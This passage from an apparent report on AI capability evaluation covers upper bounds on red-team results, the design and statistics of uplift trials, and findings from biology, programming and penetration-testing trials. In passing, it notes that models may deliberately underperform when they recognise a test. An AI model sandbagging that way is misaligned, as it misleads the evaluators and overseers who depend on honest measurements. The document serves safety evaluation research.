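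This conclusion also depends on the testers having had a model at least as capable as the one attackers will use. Testers usually work with a helpful-only model, which may differ from the released one in more than its refusals. Redwood Research warns that a model may remain averse to harmful tasks even after training meant to make it purely helpful, and so do them badly without refusing. It suggests including some dangerous tasks in that training. The developer can also run both versions on ordinary scientific questions. If the helpful-only version scores lower, the testers have been working with the weaker model. Models may also underperform deliberately when they recognise a test, and addressing that requires evidence other than a comparison of how people perform with and without the model.

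### How little a few failures can exclude

Suppose the premises about ability, tools and effort all hold, and none of n testers succeeded. The true success rate among similar testers could still be above zero, but a short calculation gives an upper limit on it.

If each tester succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced n failures in a row less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

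p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Kaur traces the usual shortcut, the "rule of three", to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule puts the bound at about 3/n, which works well for large groups. For three testers it gives 100%, so the exact formula is better there.

The last column of the table assumes that the true rate equals the upper bound and that twenty attackers try independently, each as likely to succeed as a tester.

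| Testers, none successful | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that at least one of twenty attackers succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Over 99% |
| 12 | 22% | 99% |
| 30 | About 10% | 86% |
| 299 | 1% | 18% |

These are the worst cases that the results leave open, not forecasts. Even if thirty experts all failed, in what would be an expensive and impressive test, the count alone would not exclude a success rate of nearly one in ten. A bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 testers, far more than anyone will recruit. A developer who is confident that the true rate is much lower than one in ten must therefore rely on other evidence, such as how badly the attempts failed.

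Evaluators can easily overcount trials. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each depending on the last reply, has run one trial. Kaur calls overcounting the most likely way to misapply the calculation in the evaluator's favour. An independent trial starts again with a different person and carries nothing over. If twelve testers work in three teams and share all their ideas within each team, three is a more accurate value for n than twelve, and the bound rises from 22% to 63%.

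Even the correct count is valid only if the testers are a random sample of the people the claim is about. They never are, because nobody has a list of future attackers to draw from. Developers recruit people who are available, pass a background check and agree to keep the results confidential, and many of these people know one another. Kaur shows that a clean result on one population of test prompts sets no limit on another without an assumption that links them, and the same holds for people. If 2% of attackers have a knack for guiding agents and would nearly always succeed, but nobody with that knack volunteers for tests, a thousand failures by testers would not reveal them.

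The stand-in argument rests on the assumption that for every attacker there is a tester who is at least as skilled, so any limit on the testers is also a limit on the attackers. The statistics can't replace a comparison of skill, because they apply to attackers only if that comparison supports the assumption. The comparison is hardest for exceptional people such as Alpöge.

### Why a success is harder to interpret

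When a model works alone, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. Completing the task shows that the model has the capability, whereas better elicitation might turn a failure into a success. In Kaur's example, if a procedure wrongly reports a harmful capability 5% of the time, a reproducible success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by up to 20. Finding no harmful outputs on a test where they are rare barely changes the odds that someone could find a way to elicit them.

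Expert steering makes a failure more informative, because a skilled person has corrected the model's mistakes and the combination still wasn't good enough. It also makes a success less informative, because the expert may have supplied the crucial part.

Kaur's framework quantifies this with two rates: how often testers succeed with a model that has the capability, and how often they succeed with one that lacks it. In one of Kaur's illustrations, these are 90% and 10%. A single failed campaign is then nine times as likely with an incapable model (90%) as with a capable one (10%). Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that the model is capable at 10%. After a second, fully independent failure, that chance falls to about 1%.

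Now suppose the success rate is 90% with either a capable or a useless model, as it might be for a master mechanic who ignores bad advice. Neither success nor failure then changes the odds that the model is capable. The test cannot bound the model's capability if experts succeed just as often without it. If the rates are 90% with a capable model and 85% with a useless one, a failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five independent failures are weaker evidence than one failure when the rates are 90% and 10%.

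To interpret a success, the developer needs to know what the same experts would have achieved without the model. Red-team reports rarely include that baseline, as Vaccaro and colleagues complain, and without it a success does not show whether the model made the difference. The developer can no longer use that test to support an inability claim, even if the model contributed nothing. It is better for a safety test to err in this direction, because an ambiguous success creates some more work for the developer, perhaps a rerun without the expert's hints, while a wrongly reassuring failure could do far more harm.

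### The dispute over upper bounds

Some researchers think no evaluation can show that a model lacks a capability. The machine learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as Zhang reports. Krueger did not expect any amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future.

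Barnett and Thiergart explain why failure in these tests does not prove that a model lacks a capability. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything a model can do, and further training, new agent software or a new way of interacting with the model may turn failure into success. They add that models can learn during a task. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous project might learn what it lacks from the materials it is working with, so even failure on every part is not conclusive.

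For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart ask only that testers get more out of the model than attackers could. One way to ensure this is to give testers something attackers lack, such as a model without safety training or the ability to train it further. This advantage disappears if someone steals the weights, so a claim about what the model can't do depends on the company's computer security. In 2024, they thought it extremely likely that evaluations were falling short of the standard of outdoing attackers.

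Goemans and colleagues suggest leaving a margin of safety by setting conservative thresholds, so that some improvement after release would not make the model dangerous. But a margin measured in test scores can be deceptive. A developer with a limit of 50% would have seen GPT-4 Turbo score 5% on buffer overflows and concluded that it had a tenfold margin, but using the model with the Naptime software would have eliminated that margin. A margin measured in task difficulty is safer, because a change in software is less likely to take a model from failing a much easier version of the task to completing the real one.

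Margins also shrink as models improve. Zhang notes that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model in 2025 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and that the leading models were within five points of human experts' estimated score on the same test. That leaves little margin on that skill. By February 2026 Anthropic was warning that clearly ruling out its next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

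The other reply is to test repeatedly, as Redwood Research recommends. Each result then has to hold only until the next test, so the developer needs to anticipate a few months of improvement in tools instead of all future progress. The two replies work best together, because the margin covers the improvement between tests.

Barnett and Thiergart seem right that no test can establish the performance ceiling, if the ceiling includes methods that nobody has invented yet. But the stand-in argument needs only a limit on what particular attackers could do before a particular date, which is a much smaller claim and one that evidence can support. To make that claim, the developer has to publish the test conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is really a claim about a testing configuration.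 *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that developers publish their results as lower bounds, with those conditions attached, and that outside groups be funded to attempt what the developer could not achieve.

A company that releases a model's weights can make only part of this smaller claim. It can test the model again whenever better tools appear, and so can anyone else. But if gpt-oss-120b crossed a threshold with the agent software of 2026, OpenAI could not withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. The first test therefore has to cover every later improvement in tools, so Barnett and Thiergart's objection applies almost fully.

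## How a controlled uplift trial is designed

An uplift trial measures how people perform without the model, a baseline that expert sessions usually lack. Most design choices can raise or lower the uplift estimate. If a developer wants to use the trial as evidence that the model lacks a capability, the dangerous errors are those that understate uplift.

Two large trials made these choices differently. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research group Active Site ran in summer 2025. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked on harmless laboratory tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial of an unreleased model, in which 527 people wrote plans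 for simulated attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Choosing and assigning the participants

Designers cannot recruit real terrorists, so they decide which of an attacker's traits matter and select people who have them. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum background for each field. For biology, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the field. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. In an early trial, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), half of the 100 participants were biologists with PhDs.

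Uplift can look small if participants are so skilled that many would succeed without the model, or if the task is so hard for them that almost nobody in either group succeeds. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard whose guidance on uplift trials draws on interviews with people who run them, warns against relying on convenient recruits such as a company's own employees. Such recruits may be more technically skilled than the attackers of concern, and people who know one another may share answers.

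Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, but chance can still put more of the skilled participants in one group, especially in a small trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring participants' skill and experience with AI before assigning them and, in trials with fewer than 500 people, randomizing within bands of similar participants. Active Site had an independent statistician assign participants using a public source of random numbers, so that staff could not steer promising people into one group.

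### What the comparison group may use

The most common comparison condition, the internet without AI, is getting hard to provide. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and people increasingly use AI to write web pages. Active Site gave participants its own laptops and blocked every AI tool it knew of, including the summaries in search results. But no filter can remove AI-written text from ordinary pages, and participants still have the knowledge they gained from chatbots before the trial. That text and knowledge probably make the comparison group do better than people did before chatbots existed, which reduces the measured uplift.

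Other restrictions can increase the measured uplift. Active Site's participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they could not use email or messaging. A novice outside the trial could ask strangers for advice. The ban applied to both groups, but it probably hurt the comparison group more, because participants with a model could still ask it questions.

Even a perfectly clean comparator lets researchers answer only one of several possible questions. Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a task with the internet of 2021, 8% with today's internet and its AI search answers, 12% with a free open-weight model, and 15% with a developer's new model.

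| Comparator | Question the trial answers | Uplift of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet of 2021 | How much does the model add to a world without chatbots? | 10 points |
| Today's internet, with AI in search | How much does it add for someone who would otherwise use a search engine? | 7 points |
| Free open-weight model and the internet | How much does it add to what anyone can already get? | 3 points |

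A developer's claim that the uplift is at most five points is false against the first two comparators and true against the third. The third is the most relevant to deciding whether to release this model, because people would still have the open-weight model if this one were withheld. The first is more informative about how much AI as a whole has raised the danger.

The trial's comparator has to match the one in the claim. OpenAI's High threshold is defined relative to the tools available in 2021, so a trial against today's open-weight models could find little uplift even if the new model had crossed the threshold. Inferring in the other direction is safer, because a model that adds little to the internet of 2021 should add even less to anything better.

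Updating the comparator as new models are released can also hide a large cumulative uplift. If each new model adds three percentage points to the last, five releases raise novices' success rate from 5% to 20%, while every developer truthfully reports an uplift below five points. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had worked on uplift trials, one of whom called this kind of drift a "boiling frog" problem. A fixed comparator avoids the problem but becomes less realistic every year. A trial could include both comparators, with a comparison group for each, but it would need about 50% more participants.

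Some members of the comparison group may also secretly use a model, which is much easier than obtaining an experimental drug. Suppose the true success rates are 5% without the model and 20% with it. If a fifth of the comparison group cheats and benefits as much as those given the model, that group's rate rises to 8% and the measured uplift falls from 15 percentage points to 12. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest monitored devices and an "amnesty" at the end, when participants can admit to cheating without penalty. In Active Site's exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the comparison group reported using AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

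### Access to the model and training in using it

The model group needs a helpful-only model or something close to it, because refusals would make uplift look smaller. Active Site's models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

The designers also decide how many models to offer. Active Site's model group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and could have one check another's work. That gives a good estimate of what AI in general added in mid-2025, but not of what each company's models added. A company that used the estimate for its own model would probably overstate that model's uplift, which is safer than understating it.

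Models can also change during a trial. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model refused more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. Unannounced changes can bias the estimate up or down, so interviewees want developers to guarantee a fixed version throughout a study. Active Site chose to add new models as they came out. GPT-5 arrived on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended, so the result mostly reflects older models.

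People who have never used a model may get little from it, so a trial without training may underestimate what they could do with practice. But if only the model group gets training, the lessons may teach that group some biology, which inflates the estimate. Active Site avoided this by giving everyone the same four-hour course, which included no examples from the study's tasks, before assigning them to groups. Four hours is still far less than the months an attacker could spend learning to use a model.

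Participants always know whether they have the model, and this can affect how hard they work. People in the comparison group may be disappointed and give up early, which inflates the measured uplift. People with the model may expect it to do the work and try less hard, which reduces the measured uplift. Logs of time spent on the task help detect both effects.

### The task, its length and what counts as success

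Participants can either write a plan or carry one out. Planning is cheaper and lets researchers study dangerous subjects, and Amazon's participants wrote plans for four kinds of weapon. But nobody could test whether those plans would have worked, so the scores are experts' predictions. Several of the practitioners interviewed for STREAM considered written plans a highly dubious proxy for a real threat. A model may greatly improve a plan without helping its user with the manual work, in which case a trial based on written plans would overestimate practical uplift.

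*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes "real uplift" in the laboratory from an increase in knowledge. In its pilot, some participants had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and others had only the internet. The pilot was too small for a statistically significant result, but the researchers argue that watching people work with a model can reveal how uplift comes about, as well as test hypotheses.

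A laboratory trial covers only part of the route to a weapon. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, so its trial could not measure whether a model helps people obtain them or set up a laboratory. Allowing only one technique also narrows what a trial covers, because the model might have helped with another. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warns that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied.

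Active Site's participants had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours in all) and were not allowed to study the subject outside them. In a shorter trial, the model might look better because it gets beginners started quickly, or worse because they have no time to learn from their mistakes. Because the attackers of concern are often persistent, STREAM recommends motivating participants with decent hourly pay and bonuses for reaching milestones, though bonuses also give the comparison group a reason to cheat.

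The endpoint is the result that the researchers count. Active Site's main endpoint was completing all three core tasks, which is closer to the real concern than completing any one of them. But success then becomes rare, which gives the trial little power to detect a difference. Counting intermediate steps provides more data, but partial progress helps an attacker only if it eventually leads to a finished product.

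Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. If it does as well alone as with a person, the person may only be passing on its answers. This condition works for planning tasks but not for manual ones, unless the model can control laboratory equipment.

### Grading and analysis

Graders who know which group produced a result may favour the group they expect to do better. In the Active Site trial, two coordinators who took no part in grading collected the samples and mixed the two groups' samples together. Most outcomes were instrument readings, which depend little on a grader's judgement.

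Written plans are harder to grade blind. In Amazon's trial, at least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or security graded each plan without being told whether a model had helped. Another expert joined when two scores differed by three points or more on an 11-point scale. But graders can sometimes recognise a model's prose. They will overestimate uplift if fluent writing impresses them, and underestimate it if they mark down anything that looks machine-written. Inconsistent grading adds noise, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

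Preregistration means recording the main endpoint and the planned analysis before seeing the results. In most fields, it stops researchers from searching the data until something looks significant, whereas a developer is tempted to choose the endpoint or test that shows the least uplift. Active Site registered its trial before it began and its detailed analysis plan before anyone knew which group had done better. It lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but before learning the groups' results, so it could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

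The usual analysis, called intention-to-treat, keeps everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the model or finished the trial. This preserves the benefit of random assignment, but it also counts people who had the model and ignored it, so it tends to understate the model's effect on those who use it. Understating the effect is a cautious error in a drug trial, but not in a trial used as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because it can make the model look safer than it is.

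Analysing only those who complied can also make uplift look too small. If weaker members of the comparison group drop out, the ones who remain will do better than the original group would have done. The best course is to report both analyses.

A single trial can be biased both toward and against finding uplift, as Amazon's was. One group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement just from a second day's work counted as uplift. But Gupta and colleagues called uplift "material" only if the same measure showed it both in these revisions and in plans written with the model from the start. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted rate of false alarms among all the comparisons. With 20 comparisons, for example, each would have to reach a p-value of 0.0025 instead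 of 0.05. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that corrections this strict can hide real risks.

### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size if there is one. For a 5% two-sided test with 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small effects require very large trials.

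Suppose 5% of the comparison group succeed. To detect a rise to 20%, the trial needs 72 people per group by the formula, or about 75 by a slightly more exact version. To detect a rise to 10%, it needs about 435 per group by the more exact version, or about 870 participants in total. Such a doubling could matter a great deal if success meant producing a weapon. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median size of 110 participants.

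The calculation also depends on a guess about how many people will succeed without the model. Active Site planned for success rates of 18.8% without the model and 40.4% with it, which required about 75 people per group for 90% power with a one-sided test. Far fewer participants than expected completed the core tasks in both groups. Given the comparison group's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

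### Why "no significant difference" does not establish inability

An ordinary significance test assumes that the model makes no difference and rejects that assumption only if the data are surprising enough. A non-significant result can mean either that the model makes little difference or that the trial was too small to detect one. A developer could therefore get "no significant difference" quite reliably by running a small trial with noisy grading.

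Suppose a trial has 75 people per group, and four succeed without the model while eight succeed with it. The difference of about five percentage points is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +15 points. The result is therefore compatible both with no uplift and with the rise from 5% to 20% that the trial was meant to detect.

To support a marginal claim, the developer must set a margin in advance, which is the largest uplift it would accept. The upper end of the confidence interval must fall below that margin. With a margin of five points, the trial of 75 per group fails badly. Suppose instead that a trial has 600 people per group, with 30 successes in the comparison group and 33 in the model group. The interval runs from about −2 to +3 points, so the claim holds.

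This is one half of an equivalence test, which Vaccaro and colleagues recommend whenever a result is not significant. A full equivalence test also checks that the model does not reduce performance by more than the margin, but an inability claim does not need that check. The test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the assumption that uplift is at least as large as the margin. The developer has to collect enough data to reject that assumption, which a small, noisy trial will usually fail to do.

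A statistically significant result can also be compatible with a claim that the model's uplift is marginal. If 5% of 5,000 people succeed without the model and 6% of another 5,000 succeed with it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, so the model clearly helps, but by less than five points.

Amazon counted uplift as material only if the difference was statistically significant and reached 10% of the measure's range. If a model improved scores by an estimated 12% of the range but the result narrowly missed significance, the verdict would be no material uplift. That verdict therefore does not establish that uplift was below 10% of the range, even though the threshold resembles a margin.

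Choosing the margin is partly a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, which can't be made on statistical grounds alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would raise safety concerns. If 5% of people succeed at a task without a model, that margin would treat any success rate below 25% with the model as tolerable, which seems far too lenient if success means making a mass-casualty weapon. They also ask for 95% power instead of the usual 80%, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The table gives the approximate number of people needed in each group, assuming a 5% success rate in the comparison group and a 95% confidence interval.

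| Aim of the trial | 80% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise to 20% | 75 | 125 |
| Detect a rise to 10% | 435 | 720 |
| Show that uplift is below 5 points, if there is none | 300 | 495 |
| Show that uplift is below 5 points, if it is 2 points | 980 | 1,625 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for a developer, since a useful model is likely to help at least a little.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 before anyone announces a new effect of AI. That threshold makes sense for a company advertising its product, but in a safety trial it would make it easier for a developer to report that it found no uplift. In an equivalence test, the stricter threshold would instead make the developer's claim harder to establish.

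A confidence interval accounts only for chance, so even a large trial can pass the test because of bias. If the true uplift is six points and a fifth of the comparison group cheats and gains the full benefit, the trial will measure about 4.8 points. With enough participants, the whole interval would fall below a margin of five points.

### What a trial costs and how long it takes

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to an account for METR by Luca Righetti, a senior author on the study. Righetti considers the money less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a trial well, and points out that LAB-Bench, a leading set of automated biology tests, cost an estimated $2.9 million. At the trial's average of about $12,400 per participant, a trial with 870 participants would cost nearly $11 million, although the real figure should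 be lower because most of the costs are fixed.

Time is harder to find, because companies typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, about six months after the last session. A developer that waited for such a trial before each release would fall far behind its competitors, but if it didn't wait, it would be relying on results for older models.

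Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each model in between. If a trial found substantial uplift, the company could strengthen the safeguards on a model it had already released. He accepts that this works only if the release is reversible and the danger in the meantime is tolerable, which excludes models with downloadable weights.

He also expects trials of expert teams to be substantially harder than trials of novices, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns expert teams. Each team counts as one participant, so a trial with two groups of 75 three-person teams would require 450 experts.

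## What uplift trials have found for novices and for experts

Few uplift trials are public, and in biology the largest laboratory trial tested only novices. The evidence that models help people is much clearer for biology done at a computer than for work at a laboratory bench. Trials of experienced people come mostly from software and cybersecurity, where the results are mixed.

### The first trials, in 2024

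*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial that the think tank RAND ran with models from summer 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers each spent seven weeks planning a biological attack in a fictional scenario. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9. Plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than those written without one (p = 0.64), and the experts found none of the twelve plans satisfactory.

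Both models had their safeguards on. One refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. The other answered more readily, but its users lost time getting around its safeguards and checking its answers. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the models' effect, so a large average benefit was unlikely under those conditions. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability has to hold with safeguards off, which this trial did not test.

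A team's members seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. RAND added three teams outside the main comparison. Two of them had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans were the worst and third-worst of all fifteen. The third was skilled at evading safeguards and had the best plan, though fewer experts graded it, and Mouton and colleagues credit the team's careful reading of the scientific literature rather than the model. With only four teams in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad team can easily hide a model's effect.

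OpenAI published its own trial in the same month. The trial included 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and randomly gave about half of each group access to GPT-4. Participants spent up to five hours answering five research questions about creating a biological threat. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

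Only the biologists had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, so their larger gain may reflect the lack of refusals rather than their expertise. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as biologists without it, which is evidence that GPT-4 can substitute for expertise on those tasks. However, OpenAI cautions against comparing the two groups because its students were more educated and experienced than it had expected.

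### The Active Site trial

Active Site's summer 2025 trial avoided some of these problems. Its models ran without safety classifiers, and participants had to do the laboratory work instead of writing about it. Of the 153 novices, 77 could use models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences.

Over eight weeks, staff told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The success rates below come from Hong and colleagues and from Active Site's summary.

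| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with models and five without completed all three core tasks, which was the main endpoint. None of these nine made a virus from start to finish, because Active Site ran the tasks separately and supplied some of the materials that one stage would normally produce for the next.

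In each group, much of the success came from the same few novices, who were evidently much more capable than average. Nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had completed the whole sequence. If success at those two tasks were independent, about 3% of the model group (16% of 18%) and 2% of the internet group would have completed both. The actual rate was nearly twice as high in the model group and three times as high in the internet group.

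### What four successes against five leave open

The counts are enough to work out an approximate 95% confidence interval for the uplift. The difference between the groups is

4/77 − 5/76 = 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points.

Its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance, is

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points.

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives an interval of about −9 to +6 points. This formula is rough when successes are so rare. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate with small counts, gives about −10 to +7.

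The trial is therefore compatible with models helping six more novices in every hundred to finish, which would nearly double the internet group's rate. A developer that had set a margin of ten percentage points in advance could say that uplift was below it, but one that had set a margin of five points could not. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants can swing a result like this.

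The result still surprised most forecasters. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish. Both figures were far too high, and the 15-point gain they implied falls outside the interval.

Expressed as a ratio, the forecast was that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62 that Hong and colleagues give. The forecasters may have estimated this ratio correctly but overestimated novices' chances of success without a model. Active Site made a similar mistake when it planned the trial, assuming that 58.5% of the internet group would succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production. The actual rates were 18% and 12%.

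### Cell culture, pooling and partial progress

The evidence that models helped is strongest for cell culture. The model group's success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher, with an interval of about −2 to +29 by the same formula, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the model group and 62.5% of the control group succeeded, a significant difference (p = 0.025).

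The results from Hong and colleagues call for some caution because they tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. Four independent tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive.

Because few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. The analysis treats the effects on the tasks as related, so it shifts an imprecise estimate for one task towards the estimates for the others. It estimates that access to models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If its assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 86% probability that it is above 1.

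The raw ratio for the main endpoint, completing all three core tasks, is 0.79, which suggests that the model group did worse. Pooling raises the estimate to 1.32 because four of the five tasks favoured that group. Whether the pooled estimate is credible depends on how similar the tasks are. Molecular cloning was the one task that did not favour the model group, and the models frequently gave wrong answers about it. If the models did not help with cloning, the pooled estimate is too high for any project that includes it.

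Hong and colleagues conclude that the data probably rule out an average effect above about 2.6-fold. That is well below the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect. A 2.6-fold increase would still turn 66 successes per thousand attempts into about 170.

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into steps and counted how many people completed each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. The chance of a result at least that lopsided in the models' favour would be about 1 in 180,000 if each step were an independent coin toss, but the steps are far from independent. Everyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has passed the first three, so a single early advantage can be counted several times.

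A more careful analysis uses only the furthest step each person reached in each task. It estimates an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task. We can't tell whether, in a longer trial, the model group would have completed more tasks than the internet group or the internet group would have caught up.

### Smaller trials and computer-based tasks

The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* involved ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. All ten attempted a common three-day experiment with bacteria, five of them with access to an AI model. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model completed the experiment, compared with one of the five without it.

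Even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. Four people in the model group had succeeded by the end of the second attempt. The paper gives a total of three for the internet group, but its own counts, one success on each attempt, add up to two. Biologists also helped participants who got stuck, so the results do not show what novices could do alone.

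The Los Alamos researchers consider watching participants more useful than formal hypothesis testing, and their observations did reveal how a model can fail its user. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with video and audio frequently told people to press a red button that the equipment did not have. But ten participants are too few to give a developer a useful numerical upper limit on uplift. Gupta and colleagues report that an even smaller laboratory trial by Anthropic, with eight people, found no evidence of uplift.

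Novices seem to gain much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that uplift so far affects mainly digital tasks. They also warn against comparing the estimates directly, because the studies measure such different things.

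### Experienced programmers

In trials with experts, researchers measure the time taken rather than the success rate. An experienced programmer can usually finish a job without AI, so the success rate has little room to rise.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. Each programmer therefore worked both with and without AI, which reduces the problem of large differences between experts.

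Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%. Testers in expert-steered elicitation often report whether a model helped them, and they could also mistake a slowdown for a speedup.

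The slowdown does not apply to experts in general. The programmers knew their code extremely well, which left the AI less to add. Only 44% had used the main AI tool before, and the models dated from early 2025. Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, but they could not completely rule out an effect of the experiment itself.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten people who had also taken part in the first trial, AI reduced the time spent on tasks by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

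METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the study, and between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR that they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

Holding back jobs on which AI helps biases the result downward. Suppose a programmer has 100 equally long jobs, and AI halves the time for 30 of them and makes no difference to the other 70. The true average saving is 15%. If the programmer holds back 20 of the 30 jobs on which AI helps, the trial includes only 80 jobs, and the measured saving falls to about 6%.

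This error makes the model look less helpful than it is. Trials of biologists may have the same problem as more biologists rely on models, because those most willing to join a comparison group without AI will tend to be those who benefit least from AI.

Asking people how much AI helps them avoids this problem but brings back the earlier one. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents' median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR's own staff estimated the smallest gains in value of any group studied, and METR suspects this is because they had in mind the earlier gap between what programmers believed and what the trial measured.

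### Penetration testers

The clearest recent result comes from penetration testing, which means breaking into a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by their experience of this work. They randomly assigned one person in each pair to use Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They chose this combination partly because its safeguards did not often interrupt authorised security work. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network.

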